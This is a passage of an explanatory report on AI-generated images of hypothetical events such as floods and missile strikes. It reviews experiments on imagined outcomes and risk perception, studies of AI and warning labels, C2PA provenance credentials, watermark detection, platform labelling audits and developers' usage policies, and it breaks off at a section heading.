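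According to a related idea, the simulation heuristic, people judge how likely an event that has not happened is by imagining a starting situation, letting it play out and noticing how easily it leads to the event. If they can easily imagine a storm and a high tide putting water on the promenade, a flood seems likely. A photorealistic picture shows them the last step, so they don't have to imagine it.

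Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes it seem likelier. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it likelier than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined outcome, but this had no additional effect.

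If events seem more likely when they are easy to imagine, they should seem less likely when they are hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with an invented illness in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of work from 1985). Some students imagined having symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others tried to imagine hard ones, such as an inflamed liver. The easy symptoms made the illness seem more likely, and the hard ones made it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on behaviour, in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company offered it.

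Repeatedly imagining an emotional event seems to make it more plausible. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students invented 90 scenes from their own futures, each with a familiar person, place and object. A day later they imagined some scenes once and others four times, then rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Ratings for unpleasant scenes rose from 2.27 after one repetition to 2.77 after four, and ratings for pleasant scenes rose from 2.47 to 2.81. Ratings for neutral scenes hardly changed. The sample was small and the scenes were private encounters rather than disasters, but the pattern is a reason to care about how often a frightening clip appears in someone's feed.

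### Newer results on climate risk

Karlsson, Asutay and Västfjäll (2023), in *A causal link between mental imagery and affect-laden perception of climate change*, varied how much people could picture. A thousand Americans considered four events: worsening water pollution, melting ice caps, more wildfires and more floods. One group received detailed instructions for picturing the events vividly, and another only read about them. A third solved puzzles by rotating shapes in their minds, which occupied their visual imagination. Everyone rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 100 before and after.

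| Group | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid imagery | 70.67 | 75.47 | 4.80 |
| Reading only | 72.68 | 75.41 | 2.73 |
| Imagery blocked by puzzles | 72.57 | 73.99 | 1.42 |

The rises differ significantly, and Karlsson and colleagues conclude that imagery causes higher perceived risk, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly after the task. The vivid-imagery group started two points lower than the reading group and rose two points more, so the two finished almost level. The vivid-imagery group was also smaller, with 308 people against 346 in each of the others, perhaps because more people abandoned the longest task. Afterwards, the groups did not differ in their intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways. Sobkow, Traczyk and Zaleskiewicz (2016), in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, had found a similar effect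 outside climate change. People who imagined the bad consequences of a risk felt worse and rated the risk higher than a control group did.

In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) registered their predictions in advance and found that imagining personal episodes of flooding had no effect on perceived risk. Half of their 170 Norwegian students imagined such episodes, such as driving on a flooded road or finding the basement under water, and the other half thought about future floods in general terms. On a seven-point scale, those who imagined episodes rated their personal risk from flooding at 4.75, and the others rated theirs at 4.89. Bø and Wolff's earlier study of terrorist attacks also found no effect.

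This failure counts against the idea that vivid imagining reliably makes a danger feel more serious. It is weaker evidence against Carroll's finding, because Bø and Wolff asked "How risky is it if you experience more floods", which takes the floods for granted and so mostly measures how bad they would be. Carroll asked which outcome would happen. Bø and Wolff's experiment was also too small to detect a slight effect, and the vivid instructions raised reported vividness only from 5.17 to 5.51. In their pilot survey of tourists, people who found an event's consequences easier to imagine did tend to think it more probable, but the causation could run in either direction.

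The older experiments provide fair evidence that picturing an outcome can raise its perceived probability, but the newer ones suggest that the effect on perceived risk is small or unreliable. All of them relied on words and the participants' own imagination. A photorealistic picture might have a larger effect, because it includes details that many people could not imagine, or a smaller one, because the viewer makes no effort. None of these experiments measured whether looking at a generated image of a flood changes how likely people think a flood is.

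### When nobody is deceived

Imagining a winner shifted the forecasts of Carroll's students, though none of them thought the election had already taken place. Viewers who know a picture is synthetic could be open to the same shift. The label "simulation: this event has not happened" would not prevent it, because the shift is in how likely viewers think the event is, not in whether they think it has already happened.

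Whether the shift does harm depends on what the viewer believed beforehand. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious flood on the Hamburg promenade is one in a hundred. A nudge upwards would leave a resident who thought it was one in a thousand better informed, and a resident who thought it was one in ten worse informed. Both would see the same picture, which doesn't show the probability. There is no agreed probability for the strike on Gdańsk, and a series of realistic pictures might make a war feel closer without giving anyone a reason to think it is. People who want to spread that feeling could do so without making any false claims.

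One remedy might be to state the event's probability beside the picture. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risk. A caption for Hamburg could likewise give the yearly chance of the flood shown. Another option is to show the alternative outcome too, such as the same promenade behind a barrier that held, since Carroll's students each imagined only one result. No experiment described here has tested either option with generated pictures.

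### From a belief rating to an emergency

In Georgia in 2010, some villagers fled into the forests after a broadcast about an invented invasion. An average belief rating of 4.14 out of 10 does not help predict that. People in danger have to weigh the harm from leaving, c, against the harm from staying during a real attack, L, and it makes sense to leave once the probability of an attack exceeds c/L. If L is a hundred times c, any probability above 1% is enough. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 are not probabilities, but even the corrected average of 2.13 could be compatible with fleeing.

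Averages also hide the few people whose decisions matter most. Even if 95 viewers in 100 dismiss a picture of a burning school, the other five can tie up an emergency line with calls.

Laboratory experiments could understate or overstate how easily false reports mislead people in an emergency. Participants sit safely at a screen, with plenty of time and no relative on the phone, and the headlines rarely concern the town they are in. Fear and haste could make people act on much weaker evidence than they would accept in a survey. But participants usually cannot check anything, whereas many Belgians who saw the false report of secession in 2006 rang someone or opened a newspaper's website. The timing of corrections also differs. Guo and colleagues corrected every headline within the same session, while Georgian viewers waited about an hour for an on-screen notice.

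## Experiments on labels

Guo and colleagues corrected false headlines after participants had already formed an opinion of them. A label, by contrast, appears with the picture, and people usually look at a social media post for only a few seconds. Experiments on labels therefore measure both whether people notice the label and what they conclude from it.

### Wordings compared

Wittenberg and colleagues tested their two kinds of label, process-based and harm-based, on 7,579 Americans in two experiments, in October and December 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. One of the images was a Midjourney picture that Eliot Higgins had posted. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of several labels in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post,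 did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

| Notice under the picture | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| October: "generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.14 |
| October: "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" | −0.27 |
| October: "reviewed by independent fact-checkers" | −0.23 |
| December: AI notice alone | about −0.23 |
| December: "could mislead people" alone | about −0.21 |
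| December: both | −0.34 |

A fall of 0.14 standard deviations moves the average viewer to about the 44th percentile of people who saw no label, and a fall of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th. In December the AI notice lowered belief by an average of 0.18 across posts with and without the other notice, and the "could mislead people" notice lowered it by 0.14. Together the two notices lowered belief by about 0.10 less than the sum of their separate effects. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

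Every label reduced belief, and the wording mattered less than one might expect. The AI notice reduced belief almost as much in December as the harsher wordings had in October, though the December experiment used different people and more pictures. The notice did not clearly change willingness to share in either experiment (−0.04 and −0.07, both small enough to be chance), while the other October labels did reduce it. That is a poor result for pictures of hypothetical events, which tend to lose their explanation when people share them.

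Respondents also rated how well each label helped them tell whether the post was true. In October they rated "generated using artificial intelligence" slightly below the other labels. In December they rated it above "could mislead people", although it describes only how the image was made. Many people seem to treat a label about an image's origin as a judgment on whether the post's claim is true.

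Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so participants could answer correctly by assuming that every label marked a misleading picture. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also put labels on posts that made true claims. Its 1,354 participants, half American and half European, judged 24 posts as true or false. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had images made by people, and half of each kind made true claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image, and a third saw the same labels with some misplaced.

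Labels helped a little with false claims illustrated by AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of them with a label and 82.1% without. But those who saw labels believed fewer of the true claims that came with AI images, and more of the false claims that came with ordinary photographs. To measure overall skill, the researchers used

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims the person accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who cannot tell true from false scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so the labels left people very slightly worse at the task.

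The tendency of labels to reduce belief in true claims matters most for honest pictures of the future. A post could accurately say that flood risk in Hamburg will rise this century and reasonably illustrate the claim with a generated image of a flood. On this evidence, an "AI-generated" label would lead some readers to reject the forecast along with the image.

Other experiments disagree about how much a label affects belief in the claim itself. In the two reported in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images, both AI-made and not, changed what people thought about the images' origin but not how true they thought the images were. According to The Debrief, a study of more than 400 people found that an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release on that study, describes the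 concern as one about AI-written text, and people may respond differently to AI-generated photographs.

### AI labels, fact-checks and community notes

*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of labels on a case very similar to the Hamburg request. The researchers used Grok, X's image generator, to make ten pictures for false posts, five exaggerating the effects of climate change and five about immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands, off the Dutch coast, under water.

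Each of 1,018 Dutch adults saw one post, either without a label or with one headed "Made with AI", "Flagged by independent fact-checkers" or "Readers added context". Below the heading, every label carried a notice that AI had created the photo, followed by the sentence "The claim in this post is misleading." The labels therefore differed only in who gave the notice. Participants then rated statements on a seven-point scale, including one that the islands were under water because of rising seas.

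Average agreement was 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the community note. Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so Weikmann and colleagues conclude that the labels had no overall effect. Still, agreement was 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations lower with each label than without one. Wittenberg and colleagues found a larger drop of 0.34 for a similar combined wording, but in the same direction. Agreement was already low without a label, and Dutch viewers hardly need one to know that the Frisian Islands still exist.

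No label clearly reduced belief in the climate posts, but the community note lowered belief in the immigration posts from 3.31 to 2.56. Only about 500 people saw each topic, split across four conditions, so the difference between topics should be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports a clearer result from an experiment with 2,049 people. Warnings from the platform, other users, an AI system and fact-checkers all reduced trust in false information, and the AI system's warnings reduced it slightly more than the others. Neither experiment tested a warning from the person who made the picture, who usually explains that a scene is hypothetical.

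### Influence after a warning

A picture can still have some influence on viewers who believe the label on it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a secretly filmed confession in which John Carter, an invented local official, admits taking a bribe. In their second experiment, with 275 Americans, some people saw a deepfake made by putting one actor's face on another's body. Beforehand, they saw either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was one. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes).

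| What people saw | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the video's influence, or 1.52 of the 2.43 points separating the unwarned group from the control group. Disbelief in the warning does not explain the rest, because the 47 people who had seen either warning and accepted that the video was fake still averaged 0.43, and 21 of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

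The general reminder did not make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it lowered the guilt rating for a genuine version of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because they create general doubt rather than doubt about a particular video.

Carter is fictional, which weakens the finding. Participants had almost nothing else to go on, and some may have treated the confession as part of a story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave participants more of a story, with several statements about a hit-and-run accident followed by a deepfake witness who named a politician as the driver. They ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Their warning said that the video was a deepfake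 and that its content was probably false. Warned viewers still rated the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video. When a voiceover also revealed that the witness had fraud convictions, the warning and voiceover together removed only about half of the effect.

More thorough explanations may work better. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that ordinary fact-checks did not fully repair a politician's reputation. But in the 300-person follow-up to *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a full debriefing left no measurable lasting change in beliefs or memories. A debriefing is far longer than any label, though, and participants don't scroll past it.

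These findings may apply only partly to an imagined flood. Psychologists think a discredited claim keeps some of its influence partly because the correction leaves a gap in the explanation. Somebody was driving the car, and a viewer who learns that the witness is fake has no other suspect and falls back on the accusation. A street that did not flood leaves no such gap, because a dry street needs no explanation. A status label that viewers believe should therefore work better on the question of whether the flood happened than these warnings did on the question of guilt. The image could still make a future flood seem likelier, just as imagining a candidate's win made that win seem likelier to Carroll's students.

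### What labels do to pictures without them

If some pictures in a feed carry an AI label, people may take the rest for genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI images, and judged whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label, headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

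Each label lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similar results are weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled ones.

If those figures held in a real feed, labelling would increase total belief in fakes once there were about five unlabelled fakes for every labelled one (0.091 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 4.8). That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The rise in belief was clearest for real photographs, at 0.024, where more trust is desirable. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which could be chance. A quarter of the posts in the labelled groups carried a label, and rarer labels might have a weaker effect.

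*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study of 11,044 respondents, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Explaining the policy may not help. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that, in earlier work on credibility warnings, the effect persisted after participants learned how the labelling worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to a more promising remedy from research on headlines, where marking checked items as "verified" kept unlabelled items from gaining extra trust.

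A picture of a hypothetical event becomes dangerous when it loses its context. The AI clip of a San Francisco flood reached X without TikTok's label, and the more consistently a platform labels other AI clips, the more a missing label makes such a clip seem real.

### Where the label sits

A notice can appear in the platform's interface, in the caption or inside the picture. Wittenberg and colleagues used a banner below the image, and some respondents admitted they had missed it at first. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone for at least five seconds before the video, and they expect subtler real-world labels to have less effect.

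Höltervennhoff and colleagues put their label inside the image but did not compare it with other positions. They summarise an experiment by Gamage and colleagues with ten label designs that varied in position, colour, tone and detail. All ten made people think that AI had generated or edited the content, but trust in the label depended on the design. None of these experiments tested what happens after someone copies the picture, when the label's position matters most. Copies can lose interface labels and captions, as the San Francisco flood and the pictures of Trump's arrest showed. Words drawn into the picture usually stay with it, but they have to be short, and screen readers may not pick them up.

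For images of imagined events, the best label is probably a few words in the picture, with the details in the caption. This is based on the case reports rather than on any experiment.

### One flooded street, four captions

Take a photorealistic picture of Hamburg's Jungfernstieg, a shopping street beside a lake, under a metre of water.

In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants accepted about 18% of false claims shown with unlabelled AI images. They knew they were looking for false claims, so people scrolling through a feed might accept more.

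Based on the same experiment, an "AI-generated" label would reduce the share of viewers who believe in the flood from about 18% to 15%. Sharing would hardly change. Some viewers would also become more doubtful about the true claim that such floods are a growing risk.

Nobody has tested the caption "simulation of 2100". The nearest evidence comes from harm-based labels and deepfake warnings, which reduce belief in the content without eliminating it. The caption should do better than those at preventing viewers from thinking the street is under water today, because it explains why the picture exists and gives a date anyone can understand. But "simulation" may suggest that scientists calculated the water level when a generator simply drew it, so a viewer who knows the street isn't flooded today could still be too confident about 2100. "Imagined scene, not a forecast" would avoid that problem,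 but it is also untested.

For a notice that labels an image as both AI-generated and a simulation, the best guide is the combined wording tested by Wittenberg and colleagues, which lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, against roughly 0.2 for either part alone. But "could mislead people" is a warning and "simulation of 2100" is a description, so the two may not combine with an origin label in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels on AI images seemed clearer and more trustworthy, and did not reduce engagement. The AI label might still make the forecast less credible. If there is room for only one notice, the case for the status label is stronger, because a frightened viewer wants to know whether the scene is real.

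### The cost to honest makers

The main objection to labels is that they put honest people at a disadvantage. A campaigner who labels a flood picture may lose some of the audience's trust, as the experiments on disclosure found, while a hoaxer leaves the label off and benefits if viewers assume that unlabelled pictures are real. Participants in focus groups held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues had the same worry about any system that relies on other people's honesty.

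Leaving the label off does not protect an honest maker. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. People who thought the image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower and were less likely to want its newsletter by a similar margin, even when the photograph was real. Labels modestly reduced the penalty. Participants formed these suspicions themselves, so part of the gap may reflect people who already distrusted the outlet. The penalty is also not universal. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans, though it tested labels on written policy messages, not images.

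A label on a picture of a hypothetical event can also keep an honest picture from misleading people when others share it. The objection overlooks this because it assumes that labels exist to catch liars. Higgins and the makers of the Paris film would have benefited from labels that stayed attached.

The objection holds for deliberate hoaxes when the maker can choose to omit the label. It is weaker when the generator adds the label by default, because a hoaxer then has to remove it or find another tool. How much this hinders the hoaxer depends on how well the label withstands attempts to remove it.

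## Technical tests of provenance marks

A label that a generator adds by default helps only if viewers see it. Most developers rely on provenance metadata and invisible watermarks, which only software can read, and leave platforms to turn these marks into visible text.

### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how a generator should record a new picture. For the Gdańsk request, the steps would be:

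1. The generator writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One of them lists the actions that produced the file, beginning with "created", and gives the time, the name of the tool and a code for the type of source.
2. The generator calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It leaves out the part of the file reserved for the record itself, and stores the hash as another assertion.
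3. It combines references to all the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with the company's private key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a "manifest", usually inside the picture file. A company can also store the manifest separately, for example online.

A viewer's software reverses the process. It uses the company's certificate to confirm that the signature is genuine, then recalculates the hash. If F is the file, M the part that holds the manifest, H the hash function and h the stored hash, the software checks that

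H(F without M) = h.

Under C2PA's technical specification, software checking a file must reject its manifest if the file's hash doesn't match the one recorded there or any alternative hash in the manifest. C2PA's certificates follow X.509, the standard behind secure websites. C2PA (2025) says it prefers existing standards because companies can adopt them more easily.

Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) points out that the signature comes from the company whose software or hardware made the record, not from the person who typed the prompt. A valid credential on the Gdańsk picture would therefore show that a particular company's generator made the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not who the user was or what the picture was for.

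Three of the source-type codes from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, matter here. One is for a picture that a model made entirely, one is for an existing picture that a model has changed, and one is for a mixture of elements of which at least one is AI-generated. If someone used inpainting to flood a real photograph of the Hamburg promenade, the record should have the second code and a reference to the original photograph. C2PA also recommends recording the coordinates of the altered area when the tool has them, as an inpainting tool does because the user marks the area to change. A viewer's software could then outline only the water, which would be more informative than labeling the picture "AI-generated".

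### No standard field for a hypothetical event

All of these codes describe how someone made the picture. Version 2.4 of the specification also has an assertion for AI disclosure, and Google (2026) has published code that lists the assertion's fields. They cover the type of model, its name and identifier, how much a human was involved, the scientific domain of the content and any further metadata. Neither this list nor C2PA's guidance includes a field for whether the depicted event has happened, so Content Credentials have standard fields for an origin label but none for a status label.

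A generator could still record the status in one of three ways, each with a drawback.

- It could write "simulation: no attack on Gdańsk has taken place" in the free-text description that accompanies the "created" action. Software could display this sentence but could not reliably act on it.
- It could store the user's prompt, which the standard allows. The Hamburg prompt mentions 2050, so a reader would understand that the flood is imaginary. The Gdańsk prompt has no date and reads like a description of a real attack. Prompts can also contain personal information, so C2PA advises companies to get the user's consent first.
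- It could define its own assertion, which the standard also allows, but other companies' software would not know what it meant.

The free-text description is probably the best of these for now. When someone uses a picture in another work, the specification lets software delete some assertions from the earlier record, but not the list of actions. The record also includes the date, which a status label needs to stay accurate.

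A standard code for "depicts an event that has not happened" would be better, because platforms could turn it into a status label in each viewer's language. No software can check from the picture alone whether missiles have hit Gdańsk, so the code would depend on the user's honesty or the generator's reading of the prompt. This is less of a problem than it seems, because people who make honest pictures of possible futures want viewers to know the events are imaginary, and a false "hypothetical" code on footage of a real event would probably be rare.

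### When the credential is missing

A credential is evidence when it is present and "silent when absent", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, because credentials are voluntary. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing credential would be a reason for suspicion only if nearly all content had one, including real photographs. Some cameras add credentials, beginning with a Leica in October 2023. But as long as most phone footage of real floods has none, a generated flood picture that has lost its credential will look no more suspicious than real footage.

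### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself and so does not depend on metadata. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) compares several designs. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add the signal to an image and another to find it. Tree-Ring, a research method, hides a pattern in the starting noise from which a diffusion model makes the picture. According to the paper, SynthID's watermark survives common edits more than 99% of the time.

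A detector measures how strongly the signal is present in a picture, and the developer sets the minimum strength that counts as a detection. Raising that minimum reduces false alarms (unmarked pictures that the detector flags) but increases misses (marked pictures that it fails to recognise).

As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a watermark consists of 20 bits and an unmarked picture produces random bits. Suppose also that ordinary handling flips each bit of a marked picture with a probability of 5%.

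| Rule for a detection | Marked pictures missed | Unmarked pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 bits match | 64% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| At least 17 bits match | 1.6% | 1 in 776 |

On a platform that checked ten million real photographs a day, the strict rule would cause about ten false alarms and the lenient one about 13,000. A longer watermark reduces both kinds of error. With 100 bits and up to 15 mismatches allowed, each would occur less than once in 10,000 cases. This calculation does not account for real edits, which often damage many bits at once.

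For pictures of disasters, a false alarm can be as harmful as a miss, because it could lead people to dismiss footage of a real flood. A correct detection can mislead them in the same way. Google embeds SynthID in content that its AI has altered as well as content it has generated, so a genuine flood photograph retouched with a Google tool could test positive. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a recovered watermark as evidence about how the file was made, and advise checking separately whether the event happened.

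The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an association of public broadcasters, reviewed the detectors available to the public and reported that anyone can upload a picture to Google's Gemini and ask whether it was made with AI. OpenAI now also embeds Google's SynthID watermark and has its own detector, which accepts still images and audio but not video. Meta and TikTok use other watermarks. Each company's detector looks for content from its own tools, so "nothing found" can mean that the picture came from somewhere else. Someone checking a picture of a burning port may therefore have to try several detectors.

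The detectors also miss some of their own companies' images. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested the detectors in August 2026. They found dedicated public detectors for only six of 13 companies, and only one of the six recognised every image from its own company's generator.

### What platforms do with the marks

Few people will upload a picture to a detector before sharing it, so the marks help most viewers only if platforms read them and display a label. Several audits have posted marked files to test whether platforms do this.

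In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* reported a test with one video from OpenAI's Sora. The file's credential included the words "Created using Generative AI". None of the eight platforms kept the credential, and only YouTube displayed a notice, which it put in the video's description. The same month, Indicator published an audit of 516 posts on five platforms and found that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them.

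Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

IPTC (2026) offers an explanation for some of these failures. OpenAI and Google wrote the code for a picture's source inside a C2PA manifest, using different versions of the standard, while Meta wrote the same code in ordinary photo metadata. Instagram appeared to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only the manifest. A Google picture on Instagram could therefore go unlabelled even though its file accurately recorded its origin. IPTC recommends that generators write the code in both places.

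The most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, covers more generators. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. On September 21 they posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
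| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) |

Instagram did much better than in March, when Indicator used different files. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, both of which had it. With only one or two files per tool, a single change in a company's software could shift these figures considerably.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the marks, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools still found those companies' marks. TikTok added its own credential to the files it had labelled, but the other platforms mostly did not. An image or video that moves between platforms, as the San Francisco flood video did, may therefore still contain a watermark that no platform displays.

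### How many viewers could see a label

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of viewers who could see an origin label:

V = g × k × s

Here g is the share of generated files that have a machine-readable mark, k is the share of marked files that still have it when someone posts them, and s is the share of marked uploads that platforms label. V is the share of viewers only if every upload gets the same number of views.

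In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 15 of 17 files had a provenance mark, so g, the share of files that are marked, is 88%. The other two files, from the video company Luma, had only a visible watermark, which is not counted as a mark here. Platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of marked files, so s, the share of those uploads that are labelled, is 65%.

No audit measured k, because the auditors posted their files directly. Marks can be lost by accident, and people can remove them deliberately. If half of the marked files kept their mark, which is purely an assumption, the result would be

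V = 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29.

About three viewers in ten could then see a label. The figure would be 58% if every file kept its mark and 6% if only one in ten did. The share of files that keep their mark, which has not been measured, therefore matters more than either of the measured figures.

Even these numbers overstate how often viewers see a label, because Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, which viewers have to click to read. In a wider sample of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible.

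To examine what people see on the four platforms, the same researchers searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and assessed 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning generated or altered content that a viewer could take for real, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. In the formula, 33% corresponds to a k of about 56%. This does not measure k, since creators add some labels themselves and some of the posts probably came from tools that add no mark, but it suggests that assuming one half is not absurd. The annotators counted only content with clear signs of generation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

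### Models that people run themselves

Companies run the ten tools in the audit as services. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model, and because users control the software, they can switch off the marking. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of provenance schemes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* adds that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the model.

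*Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (Chandra, 2024) describes how a community formed around a version of Stable Diffusion with reduced safeguards after its developers released the model in 2022.

If a quarter of generated pictures came from private models without marks (again an assumption), g would fall from 88% to 66% and V from 29% to about 22%. V would differ between users. A hoaxer can choose an unmarked model, so V for hoaxes could be close to zero, but town planners and campaigners have no reason to avoid marks. Open-weight models therefore do little to weaken the protection that marks give against context loss.

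### A notice drawn into the picture

A notice inside the frame doesn't need a detector or a platform's cooperation. It is also the only one of these marks that can show an ordinary viewer, without special software, that the event has not happened.

Current visible marks rarely do this. According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), Meta puts a visible mark on its photorealistic images and Snapchat overlays a small ghost icon. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a visible AI notice in 31 of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in the hand-checked sample, which also included 100 posts found with AI-related keywords. In 14 of the 31, the notice was only a small Gemini sign in the corner. Another 25 of the 31 overlapped with other disclosures, either a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption, so the visible notice was the only disclosure in six posts.

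Companies also make exceptions. The Washington Post reported that Sora's paying users could download some videos without the visible watermark, and that the version for software developers added neither the watermark nor the credential. This can be reasonable, since an architect may not want a logo across a client's building. But an exception for paying customers applies whatever the picture shows. A company could allow unmarked pictures of a redesigned kitchen and still require a notice on pictures of a missile strike on a named port.

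The invisible watermark can serve as a backup for the visible one. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Gemini identified images from Google's generator every time, even though the visible mark was gone. Five tests are too few to establish a detection rate, but the result suggests that a fact-checker could still trace such images.

None of these audits tested how often a sentence drawn into a picture is still legible after people repost it. A simple experiment would be to put "Simulation: this event has not happened" on half of a set of flood pictures, post them all, and compare what viewers can see on each platform and in the copies people share.

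## Developers' rules and tests of what generators refuse

Whether a generator makes a picture depends on the company's written rules and the software that enforces them. The rules of OpenAI, Google and Midjourney deal mainly with deception, elections and the likenesses of real people. One of Google's rules mentions disasters, and OpenAI mentions real places in a safety document, but none of the rules described here covers events that have not happened yet.

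### Rules about the user's purpose

Most of the rules depend on what the user intends. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists five kinds of misleading activity, and four of them count only if the person acts "in order to deceive". The fifth, fraud and other deceptive actions, already involves deceit. Midjourney tells users in its *Community Guidelines* not to generate images to spread misinformation or deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its services for deceit or manipulation.

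These rules give a company grounds to close a hoaxer's account, but they are little help to software that must judge a request from the prompt alone. They also do not cover most cases of context loss, such as the Paris film, whose makers did not mean to deceive anyone.

Midjourney lets people share their images elsewhere, and its one piece of advice for honest makers is to "consider how others might view your content". It also forbids users to intentionally mislead recipients about an image's "nature or source". Google's and OpenAI's disclosure rules concern only the source. Google forbids users to claim, in order to deceive, that a human alone made something, and OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) treated hiding the use of AI as a form of misleading content. "Nature" could be broader, and might cover someone who admits that AI made the Hamburg picture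 but claims that it reconstructs a real flood.

Meta may label digitally created or altered content on its platforms that carries a particularly high risk of misleading people on a matter of public importance. Because this rule depends on the likely effect, applying it would not require finding out why TripUnfiltered made the clip of a flooded San Francisco. But the rule applies to content already in circulation and does not cover what a generator should make.

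### Disasters and violence

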